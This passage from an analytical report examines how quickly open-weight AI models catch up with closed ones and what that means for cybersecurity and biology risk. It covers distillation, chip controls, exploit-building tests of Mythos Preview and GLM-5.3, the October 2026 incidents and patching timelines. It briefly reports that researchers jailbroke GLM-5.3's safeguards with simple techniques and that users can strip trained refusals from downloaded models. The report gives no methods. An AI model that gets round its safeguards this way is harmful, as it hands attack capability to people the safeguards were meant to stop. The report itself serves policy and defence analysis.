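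Anthropic says it traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders can't check these claims without the account records. Anthropic and OpenAI also compete with the companies they accuse, and Anthropic uses the accusations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports.

### How much does distillation explain?

Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't show how much the models improved. Lambert estimated that the 16 million exchanges in the February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the word fragments that models process. CNAS writes that even a third of that total would be orders of magnitude more than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used for one stage of R1's training, but on these figures that third would be 8 to 21 times as large. Only 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges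 were DeepSeek's, and those would contain fewer than 4 billion tokens.

At the same rate, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain at least 1.4 trillion tokens. But some of the traffic in the September report may not have been training data. Anthropic said that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training systems, and that Moonshot secretly passed some of its customers' questions to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's.

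Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation lets a follower train a model with several times less compute, though it calls the evidence patchy. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one part of its training method. Distillation can produce far larger gains on a single test, but these may not carry over to other tasks. It can't replace the long trial-and-error training that reasoning models need.

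If distillation made a tenfold deficit behave like a threefold one, the catch-up time at 3x a year would fall from 2.1 years to one. Distillation would then be one of the most important mechanisms, but most of a year would still be unexplained.

Nobody can directly measure how much distillation helps Chinese developers catch up. CNAS says researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data, which would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data they don't have. Chinese models do relatively well at programming and worse at abstract puzzles, but that doesn't settle the question, because programming could be easier to distil or their developers could care more about it.

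GLM-5.3 is evidence that distillation doesn't explain nearly all of the catch-up. It came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, although Anthropic had given that model only to selected partners. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Anthropic's stronger Fable model, but found its defences too difficult and turned to the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.3 then solved tasks on which Opus 4.6 had failed completely, so Z.ai must have got some of that ability elsewhere.

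If distillation were essential to open-weight developers, blocking it should make them fall further behind. Anthropic said early evidence showed that new safeguards had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90% to 99%. But The Information reported, citing anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that Moonshot used its outputs for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only 64 days behind at release. The report is unverified. If it is true, we can learn little from Anthropic's safeguards about whether distillation is essential, because the developers could still distil OpenAI's model.

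### Chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, where most leading open-weight developers are based. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. According to CNAS, Chinese companies try to make up the shortfall by smuggling chips, renting computers abroad and using chips made in China.

Hidden chips would not change the comparison between Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5 much, because analysts can estimate the compute used to train an open model from its size and the amount of training data, whoever owned the chips. Extra chips would matter more for experiments, which take up most of the compute that AI companies buy. A developer with more chips can test more ideas and copy a leader's method sooner. Epoch AI mentions chip smuggling and rental but doesn't estimate how many months they save.

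Epoch AI tentatively thinks the overall compute gap has stayed about the same, which would explain why the lag has too. It doesn't expect the gap to narrow much in the next two or three years, because American companies are building data centres worth tens of billions of dollars each while export controls hold back their Chinese rivals. Tang Jie of Z.ai has suggested that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

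Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more important, since a follower needs chips to use what it extracts. One could also reasonably infer that distillation makes them less important, because a given shortage of chips holds a follower back less if distilling lets it get several times more from each chip.

### Stolen weights and methods

Anyone who stole a closed model's weights would have its capabilities at once, without having to train a model. But the accusations of 2026 are about outputs, which customers can see, not stolen weights. Theft is also an unlikely source for an open-weight model because the closed model's owner could download the published weights and compare them with its own.

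Stolen methods would be much harder to recognise. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. One case shows that such theft is a real risk, but it doesn't show that theft has shortened the lag.

### Why give the weights away?

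These mechanisms explain how a follower catches up, but the public gains access only if the follower publishes the model's weights. Publishing a product that cost millions of dollars to make seems odd.

A company with the second-best model has trouble charging the leader's prices, but it can attract more users by releasing the weights for free. This especially helps Chinese companies, because foreign customers who wouldn't send them data can run the models on their own computers. American cloud companies offer models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot. Chinese models are also among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, though its users aren't typical.

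Publishing a strong model also raises a developer's standing. After DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025, several other Chinese companies released weights for their own models. Baidu, which had been committed to closed models, cited DeepSeek when it decided to open its own. Mark Zuckerberg gave other reasons for publishing weights in July 2024, when Meta was the leading open-weight developer. He said outsiders would help improve Meta's models and their scrutiny would make the models safer.

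The Chinese and American governments have both encouraged the practice. In August 2025, China's State Council called for a stronger open-source AI community and suggested that universities give students credit for contributing to it. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported open models because they could become global standards. In August 2026, a group of American companies argued in a letter published by Microsoft (2026) that a strong open ecosystem would matter more to American leadership than any single frontier model.

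### What would end the practice?

The commercial reasons to release open weights weaken as a company gets closer to the lead, because it has more to gain from selling access. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Meta released Muse Spark in April 2026 as a closed model, though it reportedly planned to offer open versions of its new models eventually. Rising costs also discourage open release. CNAS cites a projection that the largest training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027, and investors may not let a company give away a model that expensive.

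Governments could also stop it. The Chinese government might decide that the best Chinese models are too valuable or dangerous to share, and the US government was already considering restrictions in the summer of 2026.

If one company stopped releasing its weights, little would change as long as another were close behind. Even if every Chinese developer had kept its weights private, outsiders would have been only about three months further behind in early December 2026. They would lose access to new open-weight models only if the American companies also stopped releasing weights, and they would still have every model already released.

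## Does downloading a model give its user the capability?

Someone who downloads a model still needs computers to run it, software that lets it use tools, and enough skill to turn its output into something that works outside a test. In cybersecurity, these obstacles have become small for experts, who have used an open-weight model to build browser exploits for about $1,000 each. In biology, a randomised trial found that AI gave beginners little measurable help in the laboratory, but the trial tested models from mid-2025.

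### Running the model

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 on 25 August 2026, three days before its own deadline, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. The access lag behind Mythos Preview was therefore 140 days. The licence lets nearly everyone use and modify the model freely, so getting the file is easy.

Running the model is harder than downloading it because of its size. Sivesind reports that GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, and My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* says GLM-5.3 keeps the same base model. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 744 gigabytes (GB). An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, has 80 GB of memory, so holding the weights takes at least ten. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, with 320 billion parameters.

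Nathan Lambert had expected a much bigger obstacle. In April 2026, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he guessed that a model like Mythos Preview might have 8 trillion parameters and need about 100 H100s, at roughly $10,000 a day. He argued that far fewer people could get such hardware than could download the weights. His price works out at about $100 per chip per day, which gives these minimum costs:

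| Model | Parameters | H100s needed to hold the weights | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (Lambert's guess) | 8 trillion | 100 | $10,000 |
| GLM-5.3 | 744 billion | 10 | $1,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 4 | $400 |

A working system also needs memory for the text it processes, so the real costs are higher. But the open model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits is less than a tenth of the size Lambert had in mind.

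People disagree about whether the computing power needed to run a model is still a serious barrier. Ahmed wrote that running GLM-5.3 at a usable level takes an enormous amount. The blogger jyn, in *a year to fix security*, thinks almost anyone with some savings could run GLM-5.3-Flash day and night. At Lambert's price, that would cost about $12,000 a month, which is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for a successful ransomware gang. Storing each parameter in half a byte would roughly halve the cost, usually with some loss of quality.

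Neither version fits on a gaming computer's graphics card. Nvidia's RTX 5090, one of the largest such cards, has 32 GB of memory, enough for at most 64 billion parameters at half a byte each. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer cards match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. If that still holds and applies to hacking, by about April 2027 a gaming computer will be able to do what Mythos Preview did.

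Neither condition is certain to hold. The estimate is more than a year old, and small models may keep up better on benchmarks than on long attacks, where even GLM-5.2 stalled. Even so, Lawfare advised governments in June 2026 to prepare for everyone having a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desk.

Most users don't need their own hardware, because many companies run open-weight models and charge for each use. These companies can read requests and ban customers, so users lose some of the privacy that makes open weights attractive to attackers. But no single company controls access. AISI, for example, tested the open models through providers other than their developers. Trained refusals aren't a lasting obstacle either, because users can remove them.

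### Exploits for a thousand dollars

Anthropic measured how much AI speeds up attacks on N-days, which are flaws that already have a patch. In *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) gave each model a recent patch and asked it to crash the unpatched program, then build a working exploit.

The first test used 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript. Mythos Preview produced a crash for 14 of them and an exploit for eight. The first exploit took just under an hour and all eight took about 12 hours. Opus 4.8, a publicly sold model that Anthropic tested with its safeguards off, produced two exploits.

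Windows was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Mythos Preview still crashed the system using 18 of 21 flaws, within six hours and for about $2,200 in total. It gained full control of the computer with eight of them, for $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. No other model gained full control. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to lead to attacks, and Mythos Preview caused crashes with 13 of those.

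Each test left out part of a real attack. The Firefox test ran the JavaScript engine by itself, without the sandbox that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer. The Windows flaws are useful only to someone who can already run programs on the machine.

Epoch AI came closer to a real attack, using an open-weight model. In tests reported on 29 October, its researchers gave GLM-5.3 a version of Firefox and the code changes Mozilla had published since releasing it, including security fixes that had not yet reached users. According to *Открытая ИИ-модель GLM 5.3 научилась вскрывать браузер Firefox* (2026), the model picked out the fixes and built exploits that could read a file from the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page. It succeeded against all six Firefox releases between 17 September and 26 October, taking 12 to 48 hours for each. Epoch AI put the cost at roughly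 $1,000 per release.

The six successes were not independent, because the model escaped the sandbox through the same unpublished flaw every time. It found the flaw afresh in each case, and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. The researchers also spent about $100,000 trying to do the same to Chrome and failed, but they warned that a better model might succeed.

Exploits cost less when the attacker already knows which flaws to use. Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash public information about a recently disclosed Chrome flaw and a second known flaw, and the model combined them into an exploit. Kumari reports that this took the model eight hours and a person 20 minutes, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

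| Test | Model | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 21 patched Windows flaws | Mythos Preview (closed) | 8 full exploits | $15,700, about $2,000 each |
| Epoch AI, six Firefox releases | GLM-5.3 (open) | 6 full exploits | about $1,000 each |
| Epoch AI, Chrome | GLM-5.3 (open) | none | about $100,000 |
| Anthropic, two known flaws, one in Chrome | GLM-5.3-Flash (open) | 1 exploit | $20.40 |

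These prices cover the model's work but not the researchers' wages or the cost of building the test.

Open models are usually cheaper for the same amount of work. In AISI's simulated network attacks, a run that used the full 100 million tokens allowed cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Cost per run can mislead, though, because V4-Pro also got less far than the others. AISI made a fairer comparison using only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost 28 cents against $12.50 for Opus 4.5, so an attacker using V4-Pro can afford many failed attempts.

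### Who was at the keyboard?

Xiao and colleagues concluded that one person with no special expertise could now turn a month of patches into working exploits in an afternoon. Their tests don't establish that a non-expert could do this, because professional researchers chose the flaws, prepared the vulnerable and fixed versions of each program, and wrote automatic checks to identify working exploits. Specialists also designed the Epoch AI test, and the 20 minutes of attention in the Chrome test came from Anthropic staff. The results show how little effort experts now need to produce exploits.

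There is some evidence that beginners need less help than before. The security company Forescout tested 50 models, including open-source ones, and said the best could find and exploit flaws without complex instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that half of the models could build a working exploit by themselves, while 93% had failed to do so a year earlier. One of the two best was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model.

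Forescout's researchers also found four previously unknown flaws in OpenNDS, a widely used network program, including one in code they had checked by hand. They did this partly with RAPTOR, a program anyone can download for free that lets a model carry out security work step by step. Lambert had argued in April that people who downloaded weights would lack the tools that make a closed model effective. RAPTOR is one such tool, though it may not be as good as what Anthropic uses.

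A working exploit is also only one part of an operation. The Firefox exploit is useless until somebody visits the attacker's web page. AISI's simulated networks were easier to attack than many real networks, because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Someone using a model for biology still has to do the lab work by hand, which is where Aum Shinrikyo ran into trouble. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps with this. The researchers recruited 153 novices in summer 2025 and randomly assigned them to work with AI models or with only the internet. The participants attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

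Hardly anyone in either group completed the core sequence of tasks, the trial's main measure. The completion rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without, or about four people versus five. With so few successes, a difference of one person is almost no evidence either way, and the trial could easily have missed an effect large enough to double the completion rate.

The individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. The AI group did better in four of the five, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made success less likely. They chose this analysis after seeing the results,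 which makes it weaker evidence than one planned beforehand, since researchers can try several analyses and prefer the most interesting.

The trial does count against the strongest fears about mid-2025 models. If those models had let an ordinary beginner do a virologist's work, far more than four people would have finished.

The trial is much weaker evidence about closed models in late 2026, which are more than a year newer. It went out of date more slowly for open-weight models because they lag behind closed ones. Judging by that lag on general tests, someone who downloaded a leading open-weight model in early 2026 may have had about as much help as the participants did, though the lag in biology could be different. Nobody had published a comparable trial of 2026 models by October.

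### Attacks in the field

Investigators have publicly tied few attacks to open-weight models. In June, *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported interest in GLM-5.2 on criminal forums, which doesn't show that anyone had used it in an attack. In August, Axios reported that the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an attack on Taiwan's government, but the report didn't name the model they used. An agent is the program that directs a model and gives it tools. An open-source agent can also direct a closed model, so this case doesn't establish that the attackers used an open-weight one.

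The record of open-model misuse would probably be thin even if such misuse were common. Anthropic has documented criminals and spies using Claude for hacking, and Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* cites those reports as examples of what attackers could do with open models. Anthropic could write them because it can see what happens on its own service. When a criminal runs an open model on a private server, investigators have to find traces on the victim's computers or seize the server.

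The serious security problems of October 2026, a month that people in the industry called "Black October", looked at first like the harm that critics of open weights had predicted. Hacktron's *PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on* reports that five major incidents became public between 16 and 23 October. PHP2Shell caused the most alarm. It was a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use, and an attacker who exploited them could take control of a web server.

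Defenders found PHP2Shell with the help of AI. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that the company Calif found the flaws using OpenAI's most advanced models, as part of an OpenAI programme to fix widely used software. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, also found them using its own models. Researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never made one work. Both companies reported the flaws to the PHP Foundation, which relied heavily on volunteers to prepare the fix.

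Details then leaked before the patch was ready, and OpenAI announced the same day that it had found critical flaws in PHP. Amazon had recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the official disclosure, and doesn't know how the attacker learned of them. Once the flaws were public, attempts to exploit them reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes and hundreds of thousands within two hours, according to figures from the internet company Cloudflare in CNews' *Positive Technologies представила ноябрьский дайджест трендовых уязвимостей* (2026).

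Far fewer attempts succeeded. An exploit that works on one PHP server often fails on another, because it has to suit each server's software. Wiz said it had seen no complete attack succeed in its own data. In the most serious confirmed case, Dream found that one group had taken control of 24 Palo Alto Networks firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. Two belonged to an organisation linked to the US government. Dream saw signs that the attackers had used AI tools, but no direct evidence that AI had written the exploit.

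Hacktron tested whether AI could adapt the PHP exploit to a new server. Leading closed models did so within hours, but none of the open models it tried succeeded. If attackers used AI to write working PHP exploits in October, they more likely used a closed model, unless they had a better open model than the ones Hacktron tried.

The other incidents had various causes. One involved weak keys at eMudhra, a company that issues website certificates, and nobody has confirmed that criminals used them. Attackers used flaws in the Plex media server to install cryptocurrency miners, but Plex had released a fix in early August, before anyone could download GLM-5.3. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* describes another case from the same discussions, in which hackers had been tampering with a backup program's update servers since April. It also cautions that a rise in reported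 flaws doesn't mean successful attacks have risen as fast.

Some of that rise comes from defenders who search with open-weight models. My Big Plunge reports that Z.ai said it and Chinese security teams had found 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects while testing its cybersecurity systems. Only 53 of those flaws were public when GLM-5.3 came out, so many more disclosures were still to come whether or not attackers adopted the model.

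### Military use

Researchers tied to China's military have also used open weights. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Reuters, 2024) described a June 2024 paper by six researchers, some from the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. They adapted an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters into ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and supporting military decisions. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce them against someone who already had the weights. Meta replied that one outdated model made no difference when China was investing so heavily in its own AI.

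DeepSeek's models appeared in military products much sooner. In *Robot dogs and AI drone swarms* (2025), Reuters reported that in February 2025, within weeks of R1's release, the state-owned arms company Norinco had presented a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek. Chinese military tenders and patents also mentioned DeepSeek's models. Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products existed.

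These reports show that military researchers adopt open models, but a paper or a vehicle displayed at a trade fair is weak evidence that soldiers have gained anything useful. The Llama case is the better example of a capability spreading from one country to another, because the Chinese army could presumably have obtained DeepSeek's models even if the company had kept their weights private.

### Would an open Mythos have been a disaster?

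In early October 2026, Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought security incidents would have increased faster than they already were, but without reaching a new level of danger. His evidence was that people had been able to download GLM-5.3 for over a month and little seemed to have changed. He added that people who warned about open weights had made a prediction that events could prove wrong.

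After the October incidents, many readers told Lambert that he had been wrong. He responded on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) by collecting the predictions he had been arguing against, all from the week Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* includes another prediction from the same month, by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook.

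| Source | Prediction | State of the evidence in mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 April | Such capabilities would soon spread, and the effects could be severe | They spread in under five months; no severe effects traced to an open model |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, blogger, 9 April | Attackers with Mythos would have new exploits for nearly all software, causing chaos | A surge of new flaws, many of them found by defenders; few confirmed break-ins |
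| Rob Wiblin, podcast host, 10 April | "An actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got Mythos | No disaster, though they could download a model nearly as good at building exploits |
| Alex Stamos, April | Open models would match the leaders at finding flaws in about six months, and every ransomware group would then benefit | The first part came true early; no public evidence for the second |
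| Lambert, October | An open Mythos would have sped up existing trends and changed little else | Consistent with the record so far, but only about twelve weeks after GLM-5.3's release |

Lambert largely stood by his view, but said he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry works with software. He also gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability without predicting catastrophe. He didn't change his mind after news that the exchange Binance had paused withdrawals following a suspected theft of billions, since the cryptocurrency industry has a long history of such thefts.

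The weak point in Lambert's argument is that defenders had had more time to prepare by August than they had in April. By the time anyone could download GLM-5.3, selected defenders had been using Mythos Preview to find flaws for more than four months. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked on the day it was announced, attackers could have used many of those flaws before anyone had patched them. The calm after August may therefore be partly due to the restriction on Mythos Preview, which Lambert thinks mattered little. Testing this would require knowing how many of the flaws had been fixed by late August and how many of those an attacker could have used.

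It is also early to judge. WannaCry appeared within a month of the EternalBlue leak, but it was built to spread conspicuously. In Mandiant's cases, spies typically went unnoticed for about four months, so a spy who used GLM-5.3 to help break into a network on the day the model came out might well stay hidden until late December.

The security firm TrustedSec gives a reason to expect little change even in the long run. It argues in *mythos memory loss and the part infosec keeps missing* that most organisations suffer more from stolen passwords, phishing and long-known flaws than from new exploits.

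Saxe answers that AI provides more than exploits. He thinks no single task holds most criminal groups back, but a model on their own computers could help with all of them, from breaking in to spreading through the network. Semi-autonomous agents would do the work while a person checked on them occasionally. If he is right, fewer people would commit the same crimes on a larger scale. That is close to what Lambert means by an acceleration, so the two agree more about the form of the harm than about how much it matters.

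Anthropic's view in September, as Fasano and colleagues put it, was that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what attackers can do but can also help defenders. Lambert also thinks open models help to balance attack and defence. Neither Anthropic nor Lambert has said how large an increase in successful attacks would prove them right. Lambert comes closest to setting a threshold by distinguishing between technology companies having to work much harder to keep people secure and public infrastructure going down.

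## Can the lag be lengthened, and is it long enough to prepare?

Well-staffed software companies had enough time to fix hundreds of flaws in their own products in the 140 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Many users of those products did not have enough time to install the fixes, and replacing weak cryptography takes years. Governments and AI companies have several ways to lengthen the lag, but most slow only some followers.

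### The adaptation buffer

AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer".

Toner disagrees with people who want to stop dangerous AI abilities from ever spreading. She considers permanent restriction both ineffective and a threat to freedom, but supports delays that give defenders time. Governments can realistically monitor the most advanced models, because training one takes an enormous computing cluster. But the cost of reproducing any fixed ability, such as helping a beginner hack a power grid, keeps falling. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since soil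 contains traces of uranium.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) made a similar case a year earlier. It argued that controlling which AI systems spread blocks beneficial uses and becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It urged societies to also prepare for advanced AI.

In Toner's account, the buffer starts when people can clearly foresee a capability, so better forecasts lengthen it, as do later releases. The arrival of an open rival to Mythos Preview was hard to forecast. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the programme that gave selected defenders Mythos Preview, predicted that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights 84 days later. The forecast may still prove right, since it was about many companies, but one open rival was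 enough to end the lag.

For biology, Toner thought the buffer had already begun by 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Her suggestions include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment, monitoring disease more widely, and developing vaccines that work against many strains. These defenses can't be sent out like a software patch, and some could take many years. Governments don't know how long they have, because hardly anyone has measured how far open models lag in biology.

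### How long defence takes

A patch protects a computer only after someone has found the flaw, confirmed that it is real, written the patch and installed it. AI has sped up finding flaws more than the other steps. Developers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, according to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's first progress report on the project.

Installing patches usually takes longer. The rating agency Moody's found that it took 87 days to patch half of the flaws attackers were known to use, and 107 days to patch half of the others, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*. Microsoft's figures, reported in Cybernews' *Attackers exploit just 0.5% of disclosed vulnerabilities*, vary widely by type of machine.

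| Task | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Write a patch for a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview | 2 weeks |
| Install patches on Windows workstations | about 2 weeks |
| Install patches on Windows servers | more than a month |
| Install patches on Linux servers or for macOS applications | can exceed 10 weeks |
| Patch a flaw with no known attacks (Moody's) | 107 days |
| Install patches on network appliances | can exceed a year |
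| Move the US government's most valuable systems to post-quantum cryptography | until 2030 or 2031 |

A rough calculation shows what a longer lag would be worth. Suppose defenders find a flaw on the day they get the leading model, the developer patches it two weeks later, and organisations install the patch at a steady rate, half of them within 107 days. If an open model of the same ability arrives L days after the leading one, the share of systems still vulnerable is

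2^(−(L − 14) ÷ 107).

| Lag | Share of systems still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 50% |
| 140 days | 44% |
| 7 months | 28% |
| 12 months | 10% |

Lengthening the lag from four months to seven would therefore protect about another fifth of the systems. The true shares are probably higher, because defenders don't find most flaws on the first day and the slowest machines stay unpatched for much longer than a steady rate implies. But Moody's used data from February 2026, and organisations may patch faster now. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that customers of the security company Synack cut their average time to fix a flaw from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025.

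Public bodies are among the slowest to fix security flaws. They fixed 8.3% of their serious flaws within 90 days, compared with 37.4% for technology companies, according to figures from the security company Detectify reported in Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026). Detectify's chief executive blamed old equipment, slow procurement, divided responsibility and systems that can't easily be taken offline. Another three months' notice would solve few of these problems.

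A longer lag also does not stop attackers who learn of a flaw from its disclosure. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports the security company Rapid7's finding that, in the third quarter of 2026, attackers began exploiting serious flaws an average of three days after disclosure. Defenders who use AI to search for flaws create more disclosures. Rapid7 counted 8,539 disclosures of serious flaws in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, according to Help Net Security's *8,539 reasons to rethink how vulnerabilities get patched* (2026).

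Attackers use very few of the flaws that are disclosed. Microsoft links about 2,000 of the nearly 383,000 disclosed since 1999 to real attacks. An organisation that quickly patches the flaws attackers are likely to use can leave most of the others for later.

Cryptography takes longest to upgrade because both ends of a connection have to change. OpenAI and Anthropic are hurrying but don't expect to finish moving to post-quantum cryptography until the first half of 2027, and few organisations have as much money or as many staff. Even a one-year lag would be too short for organisations that had not already started.

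### What defenders did with the window

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). About 50 organisations took part at first. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic's partners had found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities by the end of July. Anthropic's own search of open-source software added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of all these flaws were serious. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the data came from only 33 organisations and that developers had released over 9,300 patches, equal to about 7% of the flaws.

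Mozilla got much further, fixing 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 with the help of Opus 4.6 and 271 in Firefox 150 after searching with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders can now win decisively. Attackers had an advantage because a skilled person could spend months looking for one flaw that automated tools had missed. That advantage disappears if AI makes every flaw easy to find, and Mozilla believes the number of flaws is finite.

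Epoch AI's Firefox exploits all relied on a flaw that Mozilla's own searches had missed, which suggests that Mozilla had not reached that point by the autumn. But Mozilla could fix so much largely because its programmers can change their own code without waiting for anyone else.

Open-source projects, which often depend on volunteers, have a much worse record. In May, Anthropic reported that their maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had disclosed to them. It expected many more patches soon, but some maintainers had asked it to slow its disclosures. By November, Anthropic listed 37,966 findings of all severities. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) cites an analysis by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck, which found that about 5,100 had reached maintainers and 217 had been fixed.

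The count of 217 is probably too low, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) points out that in September, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes while its detailed public list showed only 202. Even if the true figure for November was double the listed one, maintainers had fixed fewer than one in ten of the flaws reported to them.

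Some of the reports were also wrong or exaggerated. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 didn't describe vulnerabilities at all. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while maintainers rated 51.3% as serious. People have to check each finding, and Anthropic said in October that it had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. It now lets maintainers scan their own projects, which moves much of the checking to them.

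VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. That could mean defenders fixed the dangerous ones in time, or that few were useful to attackers. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that Anthropic had not released enough detail for outsiders to judge its results, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, restricting Mythos gained defenders less time than the dates suggest, because attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with public models. Mozilla found many more flaws in its second search, which used Mythos Preview, than in its first. This is some evidence against him, though the second search may simply have been more thorough.

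Defenders will also have less time to act on each report. From January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them to the developer, instead of 90, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026). Anthropic explained that other models are increasingly likely to find the same flaw, so keeping it quiet for months no longer protects users. It will allow more time for critical infrastructure and for flaws in internet standards.

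OpenAI has given defenders special access too. In June it made its security model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, more capable and less restrictive, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it said it would offer less restrictive cybersecurity safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

Z.ai took the same approach with GLM-5.3, holding back the weights for 11 days before releasing them openly. Developers typically need longer than that to patch one serious flaw. The safeguards were also weak. Fasano and colleagues got past them in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques that failed against Claude models.

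### Ways to lengthen the lag

Chip export controls make it more expensive for followers to train a comparable model. Sytsma's RAND study, *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), uses an economic model to show why this effect fades even if nobody relaxes the controls. As costs fall, more actors find a capability worth acquiring. The controls can delay the spread of a capability, but may not contain it permanently.

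Under the catch-up formula, halving a follower's compute lengthens the lag by ln 2 ÷ ln g years, where g is the factor by which training efficiency grows each year. That is almost eight months if efficiency triples each year. It is only two and a half months if efficiency grows 27-fold, the rate that would let a follower with a third of the leader's compute catch up in four months.

The executive Pukar Hamal told Axios that China still lacks the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. But AISI's estimate of the cybersecurity lag fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months while the United States was restricting chip sales. The lag might have fallen further without the controls, though this can't be observed. Toner thinks chip controls can limit how many companies train frontier models but can't stop someone from running a model on eight chips in a basement.

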